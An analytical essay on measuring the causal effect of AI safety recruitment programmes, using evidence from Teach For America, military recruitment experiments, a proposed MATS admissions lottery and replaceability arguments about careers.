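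A lottery is more reliable than a regression discontinuity. The programme identifies a group of borderline applicants it considers about equally good and draws the winners at random, so winners and losers differ only by chance. But the programme has to agree to this before it makes its offers, whereas an evaluator can often apply a regression discontinuity to old admissions records.

### Teach For America's cutoff

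Teach For America recruits graduates to teach for two years in poor American schools. It also hopes they will keep working on educational inequality afterwards, which makes it a recruitment programme as well as a source of teachers. *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (Dobbie and Fryer, 2015) uses its admissions records to estimate whether it succeeds.

From 2007, Teach For America combined each applicant's interview marks into a single score that predicted how well they would teach. Interviewers could not easily mark a favourite just high enough to get in, because they gave their marks months before anyone knew how many places there would be. The organisation had no official cutoff and used the scores as a guide until it had filled its places. Dobbie and Fryer later worked out which cutoff best explained who got in.

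The cutoff was not strict. Staff took a second look at applicants near it, and about 20 per cent of the people who received offers turned them down. Scoring just above the cutoff raised an applicant's chance of getting an offer by 42 percentage points, and the chance of completing the two years by about 36. The difference in careers at the cutoff therefore understates the effect of taking part, and has to be scaled up:

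effect of taking part = jump in the outcome at the cutoff ÷ jump in participation at the cutoff

Between April 2010 and May 2011, Dobbie and Fryer surveyed people who had applied in 2007 and reached the final interview.

| | Completed the two years | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| People in the 2007 cohort | 2,573 | 4,795 |
| Share who answered the survey | 39.8% | 26.6% |
| Share of respondents working in education | 62.2% | 24.3% |

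At the cutoff, the share working in education jumped by 15.4 percentage points. Dividing that by the jump in participation (0.355) gives about 43 points. The standard error is 13.3 points, so the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 17 to 69.

This is an effect on careers after the programme, since the 2007 recruits had finished one to two years before they answered. Every participant teaches during the two years of the programme, so a survey at that point would mostly measure whether people had started the job they accepted. However, the 2007 recruits were not clearly more likely to want to work in education in the future (the estimate was 15.5 points, with a standard error of 13.8).

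To see whether the effect lasted, Dobbie and Fryer also surveyed people who had applied between 2003 and 2006, when Teach For America admitted anyone who met one of six combinations of minimum marks. Those who met a combination were still more involved in education up to about five years after the commitment ended. This evidence is weaker because they were also about ten percentage points more likely to answer the survey.

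Teach For America can lengthen its recruits' time in teaching even if they leave sooner than other teachers, since most of them would not otherwise have become teachers at all. In New York City, about 25 per cent of its teachers were still teaching after their fifth year, whereas 43 per cent of other teachers at participating schools taught for at least five years, according to Education Next's *Teach For America’s Fast Path to the Classroom Accelerates Performance*. But a school that would otherwise have hired an ordinary teacher may have gained less than the 43 points suggest.

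### How far to trust the 43 points

Low response is the most serious weakness. Alumni were more likely to answer, even though Dobbie and Fryer telephoned the non-alumni who had ignored their emails. This matters less because the design compares people on either side of the cutoff, where the response rate hardly changed. But the people who replied could still differ between the two sides. If alumni who had left education tended to ignore a survey about Teach For America, while rejected applicants answered regardless of their job, the estimate would be too high. In an earlier version of the study, *The Impact of Youth Service on Future Outcomes* (2011), Dobbie and Fryer acknowledged that, with a 30 per cent response rate, the bounds on the effects included both positive and negative values.

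They also checked whether applicants just above the cutoff differed from those just below in 13 other ways, including sex, race and separate interview marks. Two differences were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. People just above had slightly lower college grades and higher marks for critical thinking. Chance alone would usually produce one such difference or none, so this is a mild warning that the two groups may not be comparable.

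The study was also too small to reliably detect anything but a very large effect. With a standard error of 13.3 points, it had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of about 37 points, and would usually have missed an effect of 20 points. When a study this small does detect an effect, its estimate is often too large.

The simple gap between the two groups of respondents was 38 points, close to the more careful estimate of 43. But the interval around the careful estimate runs from 17 to 69, so the simple gap could be about 20 points too high or 30 too low. We therefore can't conclude that selection hardly mattered or that AI safety programmes could use the simple comparison.

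Later research avoided the low response rate by using public records. Mo, Holbein and Elder (2022), in *Civilian national service programs can powerfully increase youth voter turnout*, matched applicants to the national voter file. Before the programme, applicants on either side of the cutoff had voted at almost the same rate. Two or more years after applying, turnout was 6 to 9 percentage points higher among those just above the cutoff, which implies that taking part raised turnout by 30 to 42 points. Voting is very different from a career in AI safety, but the method is worth copying because an evaluator can look up rejected applicants' jobs without surveying them, and can check that the two groups had similar careers beforehand.

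### Beliefs, and careers in India

Recruiters often hope to change careers by changing what people believe. Mo and Conn (2018), in *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, invited 91,752 people who had applied to Teach For America between 2007 and 2013 to take a survey, and 27.1 per cent of alumni and 17.9 per cent of the other applicants completed it. Using the same kind of cutoff, they found that taking part in the programme made people 11 percentage points more likely to disagree that poor students have the same educational opportunities as rich ones. As a check, they also asked how close people felt to the elderly, which there was no reason to expect the programme to change, and found no effect.

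Conn, Lovison and Mo reported further results from the survey in Education Next's *How Teach for America Affects Beliefs about Education*. Participants were 7 points less likely to agree that teachers in poor communities can do very little to help most students achieve at a high level. Dobbie and Fryer asked a similar question and found an effect of 65 points. Part of the difference probably comes from scoring, since Dobbie and Fryer counted only people who strongly disagreed. But the survey was much larger than Dobbie and Fryer's, and the 43-point effect on careers might also shrink in a larger study.

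Mo and Conn then looked at people who finished their summer training but spent less than three months in the classroom. On 24 of 26 questions, they found no sign of the effects they had seen in people who completed the programme. This suggests that experience in schools changed people's minds more than the training did, although the sample was too small to be sure.

In a later study of careers, *Can Service Teaching Affect One's Career Trajectory?*, Conn, Lovison and Mo surveyed about 3,185 people who had applied to Teach for India, a similar scheme. Participants were about 55 percentage points more likely to work in education than comparable non-participants. This figure may include participants still teaching for the scheme. Conn and colleagues conclude that the effect was over 40 points for those who had finished it.

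These results are preliminary. Conn and colleagues matched each participant with non-participants of similar age, sex, family background and admission score, rather than relying on a cutoff. Matching cannot account for unmeasured differences. If participants were keener on education than non-participants with the same score, they would have been more likely to work in the field anyway.

### A tutoring fellowship that feeds a career

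Most AI safety courses are far shorter than two years, so Ignite is a closer comparison. It is a paid online fellowship in which college students tutor schoolchildren in small groups. It lasts 14 weeks and takes three to five hours a week, according to Teach For America's *Show Up for Students*. Teach For America runs both Ignite and the two-year teaching programme, so it can see which Ignite applicants later apply to teach.

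*Tutor-to-Teacher Pipeline* (Jung, Robinson and Loeb, 2025) compared applicants on either side of Ignite's admission cutoff, using records of roughly 6,000 people from seven rounds between 2021 and 2024. Tutoring raised the share who applied to the teaching programme by 12 percentage points, from 6.7 per cent to nearly 19 per cent. The increase was 22 points for men, more than double the effect for women. It was 14 points for students not studying education and close to zero for those who were, most of whom had presumably already decided to teach.

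This shows that a part-time online programme can change what students apply for, and that it may have the most effect on those who had not already chosen the career. If AI safety courses work the same way, a course that admits only committed applicants will add fewer people to the field than one that also admits people who are curious but undecided.

The estimates are imprecise, though. Jung and colleagues report that the overall effect and the effect for men were significant at the 5 per cent level but not the 1 per cent level. This implies that the 95 per cent interval for the overall effect has a lower bound between 0 and 3 points and an upper bound between 21 and 24. For men, the lower bound is between 0 and 5 and the upper bound is around 40. The fellowship probably has some effect overall and for men, but either effect could be small.

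The study's estimates also cover applications, not jobs. Education Week (2024) reported that by May 2024 over 200 tutors had gone on to teach full-time through Teach For America. Taken at face value, the study's estimates imply that 6.7 of every 19 tutors who applied would have done so without Ignite. If the same was true of those who became teachers, about 70 of the 200 would have applied anyway, and Ignite added about 130. Even this may be too high, because Jung and colleagues could not rule out that people who did not tutor went into teaching by other routes. Ignite did not add a teacher if the student would otherwise have entered teaching through a teaching degree.

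AI safety programmes could run a similar study with little effort and no survey. An introductory course could ask its applicants for permission to share their names, then ask a research fellowship how many of those just above and just below the course's cutoff later applied. The study would share the Ignite study's weakness, since admitted applicants might apply more often only because the course told them about that particular fellowship.

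### What the comparison leaves out

Both designs study borderline applicants, so they measure the effect on the marginal participant, not the average one. If a programme finds an effect of 10 percentage points at the margin, it can't reliably estimate its total effect by multiplying that figure by the number of people it has admitted.

Both designs also miss any effect that recruitment has before people apply. In 2010, 12 per cent of seniors at Ivy League universities applied to Teach For America. If its advertising persuaded some of them to consider teaching, and they became teachers after it rejected them, the comparison does not count this as an effect of the organisation, because applicants on both sides of the cutoff had seen the same adverts. Measuring that effect requires an experiment on the advertising.

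Rejected applicants can also enter the field through another programme. Over a third of the non-participants in Mo and Conn's study worked in education. If 60 per cent of a fellowship's alumni enter AI safety, and 50 per cent of similar rejected applicants do so with the help of other fellowships, the first fellowship's effect is 10 percentage points. That is a reasonable estimate of the effect of adding one place, but closing the fellowship could lose the field more people than this implies, since the other fellowships might not have room for everyone.

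Other problems make a programme look better than it is. Rejection may discourage people who would have kept going if the programme had never existed. If rejection lowers their chance of entering the field from 50 to 45 per cent, a fellowship that raises its fellows' chance from 50 to 60 per cent will seem to have an effect of 15 percentage points instead of 10. Admitted and rejected applicants may also compete for the same jobs. When a fellow takes a job that a rejected applicant would otherwise have got, the admitted group gains a worker and the rejected group loses one, but the total number of workers in the field stays the same.

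### A lottery for an AI safety fellowship

MATS has published unusually detailed figures on how it chose its fellows for summer 2026. They come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed a first screen by a language model | 1,991 |
| Reached the final stage | 804 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team of mentors | 189 |
| Received an offer | 126 |
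| Went on the waiting list | 63 |

MATS chose finalists largely by a score that a language model helped produce from their applications. About 600 people reached the final stage this way in the largest track, empirical research. The cutoff is a poor place for a regression discontinuity, which would compare people just above it with those just below, because most people who cross it still don't get an offer. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* shows that mentors ranked only 19 per cent of the lowest-scoring tenth of finalists in that track. Some of those ranked went on the waiting list, so perhaps 14 per cent of that tenth received an offer. By contrast, the chance of an offer at Teach For America rose by 42 percentage points at the cutoff.

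If scoring above the cutoff raises an applicant's chance of becoming a fellow by 14 percentage points, and being a fellow raises the chance of a career in AI safety by 10 points, applicants just above the cutoff will be only 1.4 points more likely to have such a career than those just below it. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* describes three other routes into the final stage, which make the cutoff even less strict by letting in some people whose scores were too low.

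A lottery at the final stage would work better. Each mentor would first choose the applicants they definitely wanted. For each remaining place, they would name two people they would be about equally happy to supervise, and MATS would toss a coin. If each of the 63 people on the waiting list were in a different pair, there would be 63 winners and 63 losers, and the other 63 offers would go to the mentors' first choices.

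There is some evidence that mentors would lose little by leaving some admissions decisions to chance, though they may dislike doing so. According to *MATS fellow selection*, the information in applications explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. A coding test predicted who got in but not how highly their mentors rated them. The ratings cover only people whom MATS admitted, so the test may still be good at identifying people who would have struggled. But the results suggest that nobody can reliably rank applicants of similar strength.

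MATS should choose its measure of success before the follow-up begins. Every fellow works on AI safety during the fellowship, so MATS should check outcomes after the fellowship and any extension have ended. Staff could then look up the public profiles of all 126 people.

Some losers will become fellows later. In MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 26 per cent of the 2026 applicants said they had applied before, and mentors ranked 15 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent of the newcomers. An evaluator should keep everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if a loser gets in the following year. Moving the losers who later got in to the winners' group would leave a higher share of people who had given up among the remaining losers, and make the fellowship look better than it is. The evaluator then has to scale up the difference between the groups,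 as at Teach For America. MATS asks applicants only whether they have applied before. The analysis recommends recording when they applied and how far they got, which would also help an evaluator to follow the losers.

### How many people a lottery needs

One round of MATS is too small to detect a moderate effect. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

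- p₁ is the share of losers who later work in the field.
- p₂ is the share of winners who do.
- 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is no effect and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

If 50 per cent of the losers and 60 per cent of the winners work in AI safety, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) ÷ 0.01, which is about 385. A slightly more exact formula gives roughly 390.

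| Losers in the field | Winners in the field | People per group | Rounds of MATS, with 63 pairs in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 1,560 | 25 |
| 50% | 60% | 385 | 7 |
| 50% | 70% | 90 | 2 |
| 50% | 75% | 55 | 1 |

These figures assume that every winner takes part and no loser does. If 85 per cent of winners attend and 15 per cent of losers get in later, a 10-point effect becomes a 7-point difference between the groups, and the number needed doubles to about 790 per group. A regression discontinuity usually needs even more people, because the evaluator must also estimate how outcomes change with the score. Mo and Conn had over 19,000 completed surveys from seven cohorts, averaging about 2,800 per cohort, and warned that they could not reliably detect effects in a single cohort.

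Even at three rounds a year, MATS would need more than two years to run seven, and the fellowship might change a lot in that time. It accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, according to *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*. A borderline applicant in 2022 was probably much less experienced than one today, so an average over many rounds may not describe any single round well.

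Larger programmes could get an answer sooner. If SPAR, Kairos's remote programme, chose 250 of its participants by lottery from 500 borderline applicants, it could detect a rise from 20 to about 31 per cent in a single round. Several smaller fellowships could also run lotteries in the same year and combine their results, if they agreed beforehand on what counts as working in AI safety.

Even one lottery round at MATS would be useful. If 60 per cent of the winners and 50 per cent of the losers later worked in the field, the 95 per cent interval for the difference would run from about −7 to 27 percentage points. That result would not settle whether the fellowship helps borderline applicants, but it would be strong evidence against a claim that it raises their chance of working in the field by 40 points.

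It would also test self-reports. Before anyone checked what the losers were doing, MATS could ask the winners how likely they would have been to work in AI safety if they had lost. Suppose their average answer was 30 per cent, and 50 per cent of the 63 losers were working in the field. The true rate for people like them would probably be between 38 and 62 per cent, so the winners would have given the fellowship too much credit. Programmes that cannot run a lottery could then be more sceptical of similar answers from their own participants.

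## Testing outreach by varying it

Outreach reaches people before they apply for anything. A recruiter can measure its effect by running a campaign in some places and not in others, then counting everyone from each place who enters the field. If ten cities with a campaign produce 60 entrants and ten similar cities without one produce 45, the best estimate is that the campaign added 15.

A recruiter can estimate a campaign's effect by running it in some cities and not others, then comparing how many people enter AI safety in each group. This doesn't require anyone to say what influenced them, and it counts people who never joined a programme. The recruiter should choose the cities at random, since otherwise the campaign will tend to go where people are already interested. With random choice, people who would have entered anyway are about equally common in both groups, so they cancel out. The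 same design works for varying the number of recruiters or what they offer.

The US armed forces have tested their outreach this way several times. They have relied on volunteers since the draft ended in 1972, and in the 1980s they needed about 300,000 a year. Every recruit signs a contract, so the Department of Defense can count entrants from each area without a survey.

### Bonuses that moved people between jobs

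*The Navy Enlistment Marketing Experiment* (Carroll et al., 1985) describes a one-year trial in which the Navy varied its advertising and number of recruiters. Having more recruiters made a significant difference, but only some kinds of advertising worked. Carroll and colleagues also concluded that the Navy's efforts enlarged the total market for enlistments, so its gains did not all come from the other services.

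A later Army trial shows how many of the extra recruits had only changed jobs. In *The Enlistment Bonus Experiment*, Polich, Dertouzos and Press (1986) of RAND, a research institute, tested larger cash bonuses for people who signed up for certain combat jobs. Only "high-quality" recruits, who had finished high school and scored in the top half on an aptitude test, could get a bonus. RAND assigned recruiting areas at random while keeping the groups similar in past enlistment, unemployment and other respects. From July 1982 to June 1984, areas with 70 per cent of the population kept the old bonus of $5,000 for four years' service. Areas with another 15 per cent offered $8,000, and the rest offered a choice of $8,000 for four years or $4,000 for three.

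The $8,000 bonus alone raised high-quality Army enlistments by 4.1 per cent, and the choice of two bonuses raised them by 5.0 per cent. The 95 per cent intervals run from about −1 to 9 per cent and from about 0 to 10. The effect on the combat jobs was much larger. Polich and colleagues projected what would happen in a year if the Army offered both bonuses nationwide:

| High-quality Army recruits | Old bonus | Both new bonuses | Change |
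|---|---|---|---|
| Combat jobs with the bonus | 13,801 | 20,510 | +6,709 |
| All other jobs | 42,438 | 38,552 | −3,886 |
| Total | 56,239 | 59,062 | +2,823 |

Only 42 per cent of the extra recruits in combat jobs would not otherwise have joined the Army. The rest would have joined it to do other jobs. This still suited the Army, which was short of combat soldiers, and recruits also signed up for longer. But counting only the combat jobs would have made the bonuses look more than twice as effective at recruitment as they were. Even the figure of 2,823 may be too high, since it includes anyone who would otherwise have joined another service. An earlier trial of education benefits, which RAND also analysed, raised high-quality Army enlistments by 9 per cent without harming the other services.

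The Army had to pay the extra $3,000 to everyone who qualified, including people who would have signed up for the old bonus. On Polich and colleagues' figures, about five and a half people received the extra money for each recruit it added, so each added recruit cost around $16,000. A fellowship that raises its stipend faces the same problem if most of its fellows would have come for less.

The estimates of 4.1 and 5.0 per cent also depend on recruiters working as hard as before. Recruiters had monthly quotas, and anyone who beat their quota risked getting a higher one. Polich and colleagues estimated that when 10 per cent more people were willing to enlist, recruiters reduced their effort by 2.8 per cent. Unless the Army raised its quotas, a potential gain of 5.0 per cent would shrink to about 3.6 per cent. Similarly, outreach that doubles applications to a course may add few entrants to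 the field if the course still has only 60 places.

In *The Multiple Option Recruiting Experiment*, Haggstrom, Blaschke and colleagues (1981) tested incentives that included two-year enlistments and better education benefits, and none drew a sizeable response. The researchers warned that such offers might harm the military in the long run, because fewer people stayed on after their first term.

### When recruiters compete

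The US military services recruit from the same pool of young people, much as AI safety programmes do. In the 1984 fiscal year, the Department of Defense varied both the services' own advertising and their joint advertising across 72 media markets. Carroll (1987), in *DoD Advertising Mix Test*, found that areas with about 40 per cent less advertising had as many enlistments as the others, and sometimes more. The original plan had nine combinations of budgets, but the test used only four because of cost and difficulty. This made it harder to separate the effect of spending less from the effect of changing the mix of advertising.

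In *The Effects of Military Advertising*, Dertouzos (1989) reanalysed the same trial and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that the services generally gained recruits from extra advertising, and that each service's adverts helped the others recruit. The National Academies' *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources* describes the effects he found as modest and the trial's design as too flawed for its data to be of much use.

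The two conclusions are easier to reconcile if the true effect was small. One estimate for the Navy implies that doubling its advertising would raise high-quality enlistments by about 5 per cent. At that rate, a 40 per cent cut would lower them by 2 or 3 per cent. The advertising trial could easily have missed a fall of that size, since the bonus experiment had a similar number of areas and ran for twice as long, and its standard error was still about 2.4 percentage points. Earlier adverts may also have continued to have an effect. In an illustration from the National Academies, public awareness fades by 10 per cent a month, so about 80 per cent of it would remain two months after all advertising stopped, and less than 30 per cent after a year.

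By the early 2000s the services seem to have been taking more recruits from one another. In *The Cost-Effectiveness of Military Advertising* (2009), RAND estimated that the Army's adverts brought in about 13,000 contracts a year, but that competing adverts from the other services offset about half its gains. Advertising by all the services still accounted for nearly 40,000 contracts, so the services cannot only have been taking recruits from each other. This is weaker evidence than a trial, because nobody assigned the advertising at random and the services' records had large gaps.

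RAND also compared what it cost to get one more recruit by different methods, in the prices of the time. The earlier figures are for high-quality men and the later ones for Army contracts.

| Method | Early 1980s | 2002–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| More advertising | $6,000 | $10,000 |
| More recruiters | $5,400 | $15,000 |
| Larger bonuses | $16,000 | Over $90,000 |

These are marginal costs, and they depend on how much the Army already spends. RAND estimated that the Army's general television adverts did almost nothing until it spent over $30 million a year on them, and that their effect eventually levelled off. RAND assumed a curve of roughly this shape in its model, so the threshold is uncertain. If AI safety campaigns also have a threshold, a test that spreads a small budget over many cities could show no effect even if a concentrated campaign would have worked.

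The National Academies collected estimates from many studies, which on average imply that 10 per cent more recruiters would produce 5.5 per cent more high-quality recruits. An added recruiter therefore brings in a little over half as many as the average recruiter. The estimates ranged from about 1 per cent to over 16 per cent, excluding one negative estimate. Still, a funder who divides a programme's entrants by its number of organisers should expect the next organiser to add fewer than that average.

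### Changing who applies

Outreach can also change the quality of the people who apply. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied this in a Mexican government programme that was hiring 350 community development agents for poor and often violent areas. In 2011 the programme advertised a monthly wage of 5,000 pesos at 65 randomly chosen recruitment sites and 3,750 pesos at the other 41.

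According to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, applicants at the sites offering the higher wage had earned 22 per cent more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on an IQ test. They also scored slightly higher on motivation for public service, which is some reassurance that higher pay does not attract people who care less about the work. The higher wage raised the share who accepted a job offer from 43 to 58 per cent. But the researchers did not measure how well anyone did the job.

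Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) did measure performance in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*. Zambia's government was hiring two health workers for each of 167 rural communities. The recruitment posters emphasised serving the community in some districts and a career in the civil service in others. The government then gave everyone it hired the same information about careers and trained them together for a year, so any later difference between the two groups' work should come from who had applied and been chosen.

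The career posters attracted applicants who were more talented on average but cared less about helping others. Among the most talented applicants, however, those drawn by the career posters cared just as much. Ashraf and colleagues argue that talented people have better-paid alternatives, so those who apply for a job like this tend to care about it. The selection panels mostly picked the most talented applicants, so they got better workers who were just as committed. Workers recruited through the career posters made 29 per cent more household visits, and the share of young children who were underweight fell by 25 per cent in the communities they served.

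The number of jobs was the same in both groups of districts, so a count of entrants would not have shown this benefit. In the formula for entrant-equivalents, it counts as an improvement in the quality of work. The result also depends on selection. A fellowship that takes the best 5 per cent of its applicants could probably advertise good careers without losing committed people, but an open course that admits nearly everyone would get the average applicant, who was less committed in Zambia.

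### What carries over to AI safety

The Army enlisted about 56,000 high-quality men in the 1984 fiscal year, whereas McAleese's counts and growth rates imply that AI safety gains about 280 people a year, net of departures. If a campaign covered half the places these people come from and raised entry there by 5 per cent, about as much as the Army's bonuses did, the covered half would produce 147 entrants and the other half 140. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 17, so a year's data could not reveal the effect. A trial is worth running only for outreach that might raise entry by 50 per cent or more in the places it reaches.

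The value of recruits also varies much more in AI safety than in the Army. The Army can treat two infantry recruits with similar test scores as roughly equal, but one AI safety entrant might found an important organisation while another leaves after a year. If an evaluator weighted entrants by the value of their work, the result could depend on which group of places the founder happened to come from. A safer main result is the number of entrants, with their quality reported separately.

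The field has no central record of who enters it, but it is small enough that an evaluator could build one from the staff lists of every known organisation, noting where each person studied and when. This would take much less work than following tens of thousands of students.

Joining the Army for a bonus is very different from taking up AI safety research, so the percentages from the military trials probably don't apply here, but the patterns are more likely to. Outreach for one kind of work may draw people away from another, so an evaluator of a campaign for interpretability researchers should also count people entering evaluations and policy. Programmes may also take recruits from each other while still enlarging the field.

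### A trial with student groups

University groups are a good subject for a trial because many people credit a group with bringing them into AI safety, and each group serves a fairly distinct population. Kairos, which funds most of them, could list universities where a capable person has asked for money to start a group or pay an organiser. If it can't fund them all, it could pair universities by size, strength in computer science and number of past applicants to AI safety fellowships, then toss a coin to decide which one in each pair gets three years of funding. The other could still run a group without the money, so the trial would measure the effect of the funding, which is what a funder needs to know.

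Before the coin tosses, Kairos should publish how it defines an entrant and when it will count entrants. For example, it could count everyone who was enrolled at one of the universities during the trial and works full-time in AI safety three years after the funding ends, whether or not they ever went to a meeting. Whoever searches for these people should not know which universities won the tosses.

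Counting again three years later would help to separate new entrants from people whom the funding only led to enter sooner. If the funded universities are 20 entrants ahead at the first count and only 5 ahead at the second, most of the 20 would probably have entered later anyway. If the gap is still 20, the funding probably created new entrants.

Small numbers are the most serious difficulty. If universities without funding produce one entrant each on average, and funding raises that to 1.5, Kairos would need about 80 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If funding doubles the number of entrants, about 25 pairs would be enough. Both figures assume that paired universities differ only by chance, so in practice Kairos would need more pairs.

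The six-year wait is almost as serious a problem, because funders will not want to postpone their decisions that long. Evaluators could get an earlier answer from applications to research fellowships, which are also much more numerous. If the main fellowships all asked applicants where and when they had studied, an evaluator could compare the two sets of universities within a year or two. But as with the tutoring fellowship Ignite, a rise in applications would not prove that more people will enter the field.

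Spillover between sites would make the funding look less effective than it is. A funded group may welcome students from a nearby university that lost the coin toss, or put its talks online. Choosing universities that are far apart would reduce this. Other donors might also fund the universities that lost, and the trial would then measure what Kairos's money adds to theirs, so the evaluator should record what every university received and from whom.

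An advertising campaign could use the same design with cities instead of universities, since online adverts can target people by location. Many people move to take a job in AI safety, so the evaluator would need to know where they lived during the campaign. Books and podcasts are harder to test because nobody can easily withhold them from one city. Their publishers could promote them in randomly chosen weeks and count applications to courses, but could not trace a career that starts three years later to a particular week.

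Competition for places has the opposite effect to spillover, making outreach look more effective than it is. Competition for jobs can cause the same error when an evaluator compares admitted with rejected applicants. If funding helps half of the universities win 60 of 100 fellowship places instead of 50, the other half gets only 40, and the trial shows a gap of 20 even though the total number of fellows has not changed. Random assignment cannot correct for this, so the evaluator also has to find out whether fellowships and employers would take more people if more good candidates applied.

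## Checking whether someone else would have done the job

Even a perfect trial of a student group could overstate what the group added to the field, because other applicants might have done its members' jobs just as well. The replacement factor r in the formula for entrant-equivalents accounts for this. When r is 0.3, ten new entrants add about as much work as three people who displaced nobody.

Most of the thinking about r comes from effective altruists who were choosing careers and wanted to know how much good they would do by taking a particular job.

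### The argument and the retreat from it

80,000 Hours used to explain replaceability with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If she had chosen another career, someone else would probably have performed many of them, so her choice to become a surgeon saved fewer than 100 people.

The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) gives a numerical example of a similar case in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. Sophie saves ten lives a week working for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient who would save nine, so her true contribution is one life a week. MacAskill was arguing that people like Sophie should often take a highly paid job and donate much of the salary instead.

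When he estimated how much more good a donor would do than a charity worker, he assumed that 50 per cent of the worker's benefit would happen anyway, well below the 90 per cent in his example. A donor could pay for two workers at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and only half of the good she would have done as a charity worker depended on her, so donating would do 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as much good. Without the adjustment for replaceability, the figure would still be 20, so his conclusion hardly depended on that argument. In a footnote, he conceded that replacement can be much more complicated than in the example.

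Paul Christiano, who later became known for research on AI alignment, had already tried to work through the complications in *Replaceability* (2013), which presents a series of views, each less naive than the last. The simplest counts only what the job achieves, and the next assumes that someone else would do it anyway. But an extra worker also slightly lowers wages, so employers hire a little more. Anyone the worker displaces takes another job, perhaps displacing someone there, so the effects spread through the economy. Christiano was unsure whether his later steps were right and hoped that people who knew more economics would take them up.

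By 2015, 80,000 Hours still accepted the basic argument but thought people were giving it too much weight, because a skilled post might otherwise stay empty or go to someone much weaker, and the runner-up is free to do useful work elsewhere. It also pointed out that some impact can remain after the discount. If others would have done half of the surgeon's operations, she has still saved 50 people. It apologised for its oversimplified view that people's direct impact is typically close to zero, which it had also used to partly defend taking potentially harmful jobs.

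80,000 Hours offered no data on how often posts go unfilled. It relied on employers' reports that hiring was very hard, and it advised readers to ask a potential employer what it would do if it couldn't hire them. That is good advice for one person with a job offer, but someone evaluating a programme with hundreds of alumni also needs a way to turn the employers' answers into a number.

### What one more worker adds

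The simplest model treats the field as a labour market in which all workers are equally good. It depends on two elasticities, which measure how strongly employers and workers respond to pay:

- e_d is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which employers increase the number of jobs when pay falls by 1 per cent.
- e_s is the elasticity of supply, the percentage of workers who leave, or never join, when pay falls by 1 per cent.

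Suppose a field has Q workers and one more person joins. Pay falls by a small fraction f until the number of jobs matches the number of workers again. Employers create e_d × f × Q jobs, and e_s × f × Q other people leave. Together these make room for exactly one newcomer:

(e_d × f × Q) + (e_s × f × Q) = 1

It follows that f × Q = 1 ÷ (e_d + e_s). The number of jobs created is therefore:

net addition = e_d ÷ (e_d + e_s)

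If e_d is 1 and e_s is 2, each newcomer adds a third of a job on average. When 300 people join, the field gains 100 jobs and 200 other people leave or never come. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* explains that this average can arise because most newcomers change nothing, but occasionally one leads an employer to create a whole post.

| How employers behave | e_d | e_s | Net addition |
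|---|---|---|---|
| They have a fixed number of posts | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| They respond half as strongly as workers | 1 | 2 | 1/3 |
| They respond as strongly as workers | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| They hire everyone above a certain standard | Extremely large | 2 | Nearly 1 |

In the same article, 80,000 Hours suggests that the net addition in the charity sector is between 0.5 and 1, because people who badly want to work for charities don't leave when pay falls slightly. This assumes that charities cut pay when they have plenty of applicants and spend the savings on more staff. If they keep pay the same and turn good applicants away, one more applicant adds no jobs.

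Kuhn argues in *Replaceability arguments are overblown* that many firms hire everyone who is good enough, citing Jane Street, a trading firm that was expanding as fast as it could find people able to do the work. Christiano replied in the comments that firms gradually raise their standard as more good people enter an industry, because each additional one is worth less to it. One more good applicant may then add well under one worker to the industry, even if every firm honestly says it would hire anyone who met its standard. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours guessed that adding one worker to an ordinary job market adds between 0.2 and 0.8 of a job.

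Elasticities are difficult to measure, so a more precise estimate is hard to give. 80,000 Hours cites one study that put the elasticity of nurses' supply to an individual hospital between 1.3 and 3.8, and another that put it at 0.1. Across these estimates, with an e_d of 1, the net addition could be anywhere from 0.21 to 0.91. There appear to be no estimates for AI safety.

The answer can also depend on the stage at which someone joins. British medical schools have a roughly fixed number of places, so a student who takes one adds no doctors. But a qualified doctor who decides to stay in medicine adds about 0.6 of a doctor, by an estimate that 80,000 Hours considers reasonable. Similarly, persuading one more student to apply to a fellowship that already fills its places may add nobody to AI safety, while persuading an experienced researcher to switch fields may add most of a researcher.

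### How much better the best candidate is

Workers differ in ability, so a recruit can add something even when the number of jobs is fixed. 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019) uses simple simulations to show that how much a recruit adds depends on the spread of ability among the applicants.

If ability follows a normal distribution, the best of ten applicants is on average 0.54 standard deviations better than the second-best. The gap is 0.36 with 100 applicants and about 0.3 with 1,000. If a standard deviation is 30 per cent of an average applicant's output, the best of 100 would produce about 1.75 times the average and the second-best about 1.64 times, so the second-best would have done 94 per cent as much as the best.

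In other kinds of work, a few people may produce far more than everyone else. A Pareto distribution describes this pattern. If its exponent is 2, each doubling of output cuts the share of people who reach it to a quarter, and the best applicant would produce on average twice as much as the second-best, however many apply. A few extraordinary people pull this average up, but in half of all searches the best applicant would produce less than 1.41 times as much. Averaged over many searches, the second-best applicant would produce about two thirds as much as the best.

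80,000 Hours simulated applicants whose ability followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of exceptional people. The gap between the best two applicants grew as more people applied, so if the best one dropped out, an equally good replacement could be harder to find among 500 applicants than among 20. When the spread of ability was somewhat narrower, the gap stayed the same however many applied.

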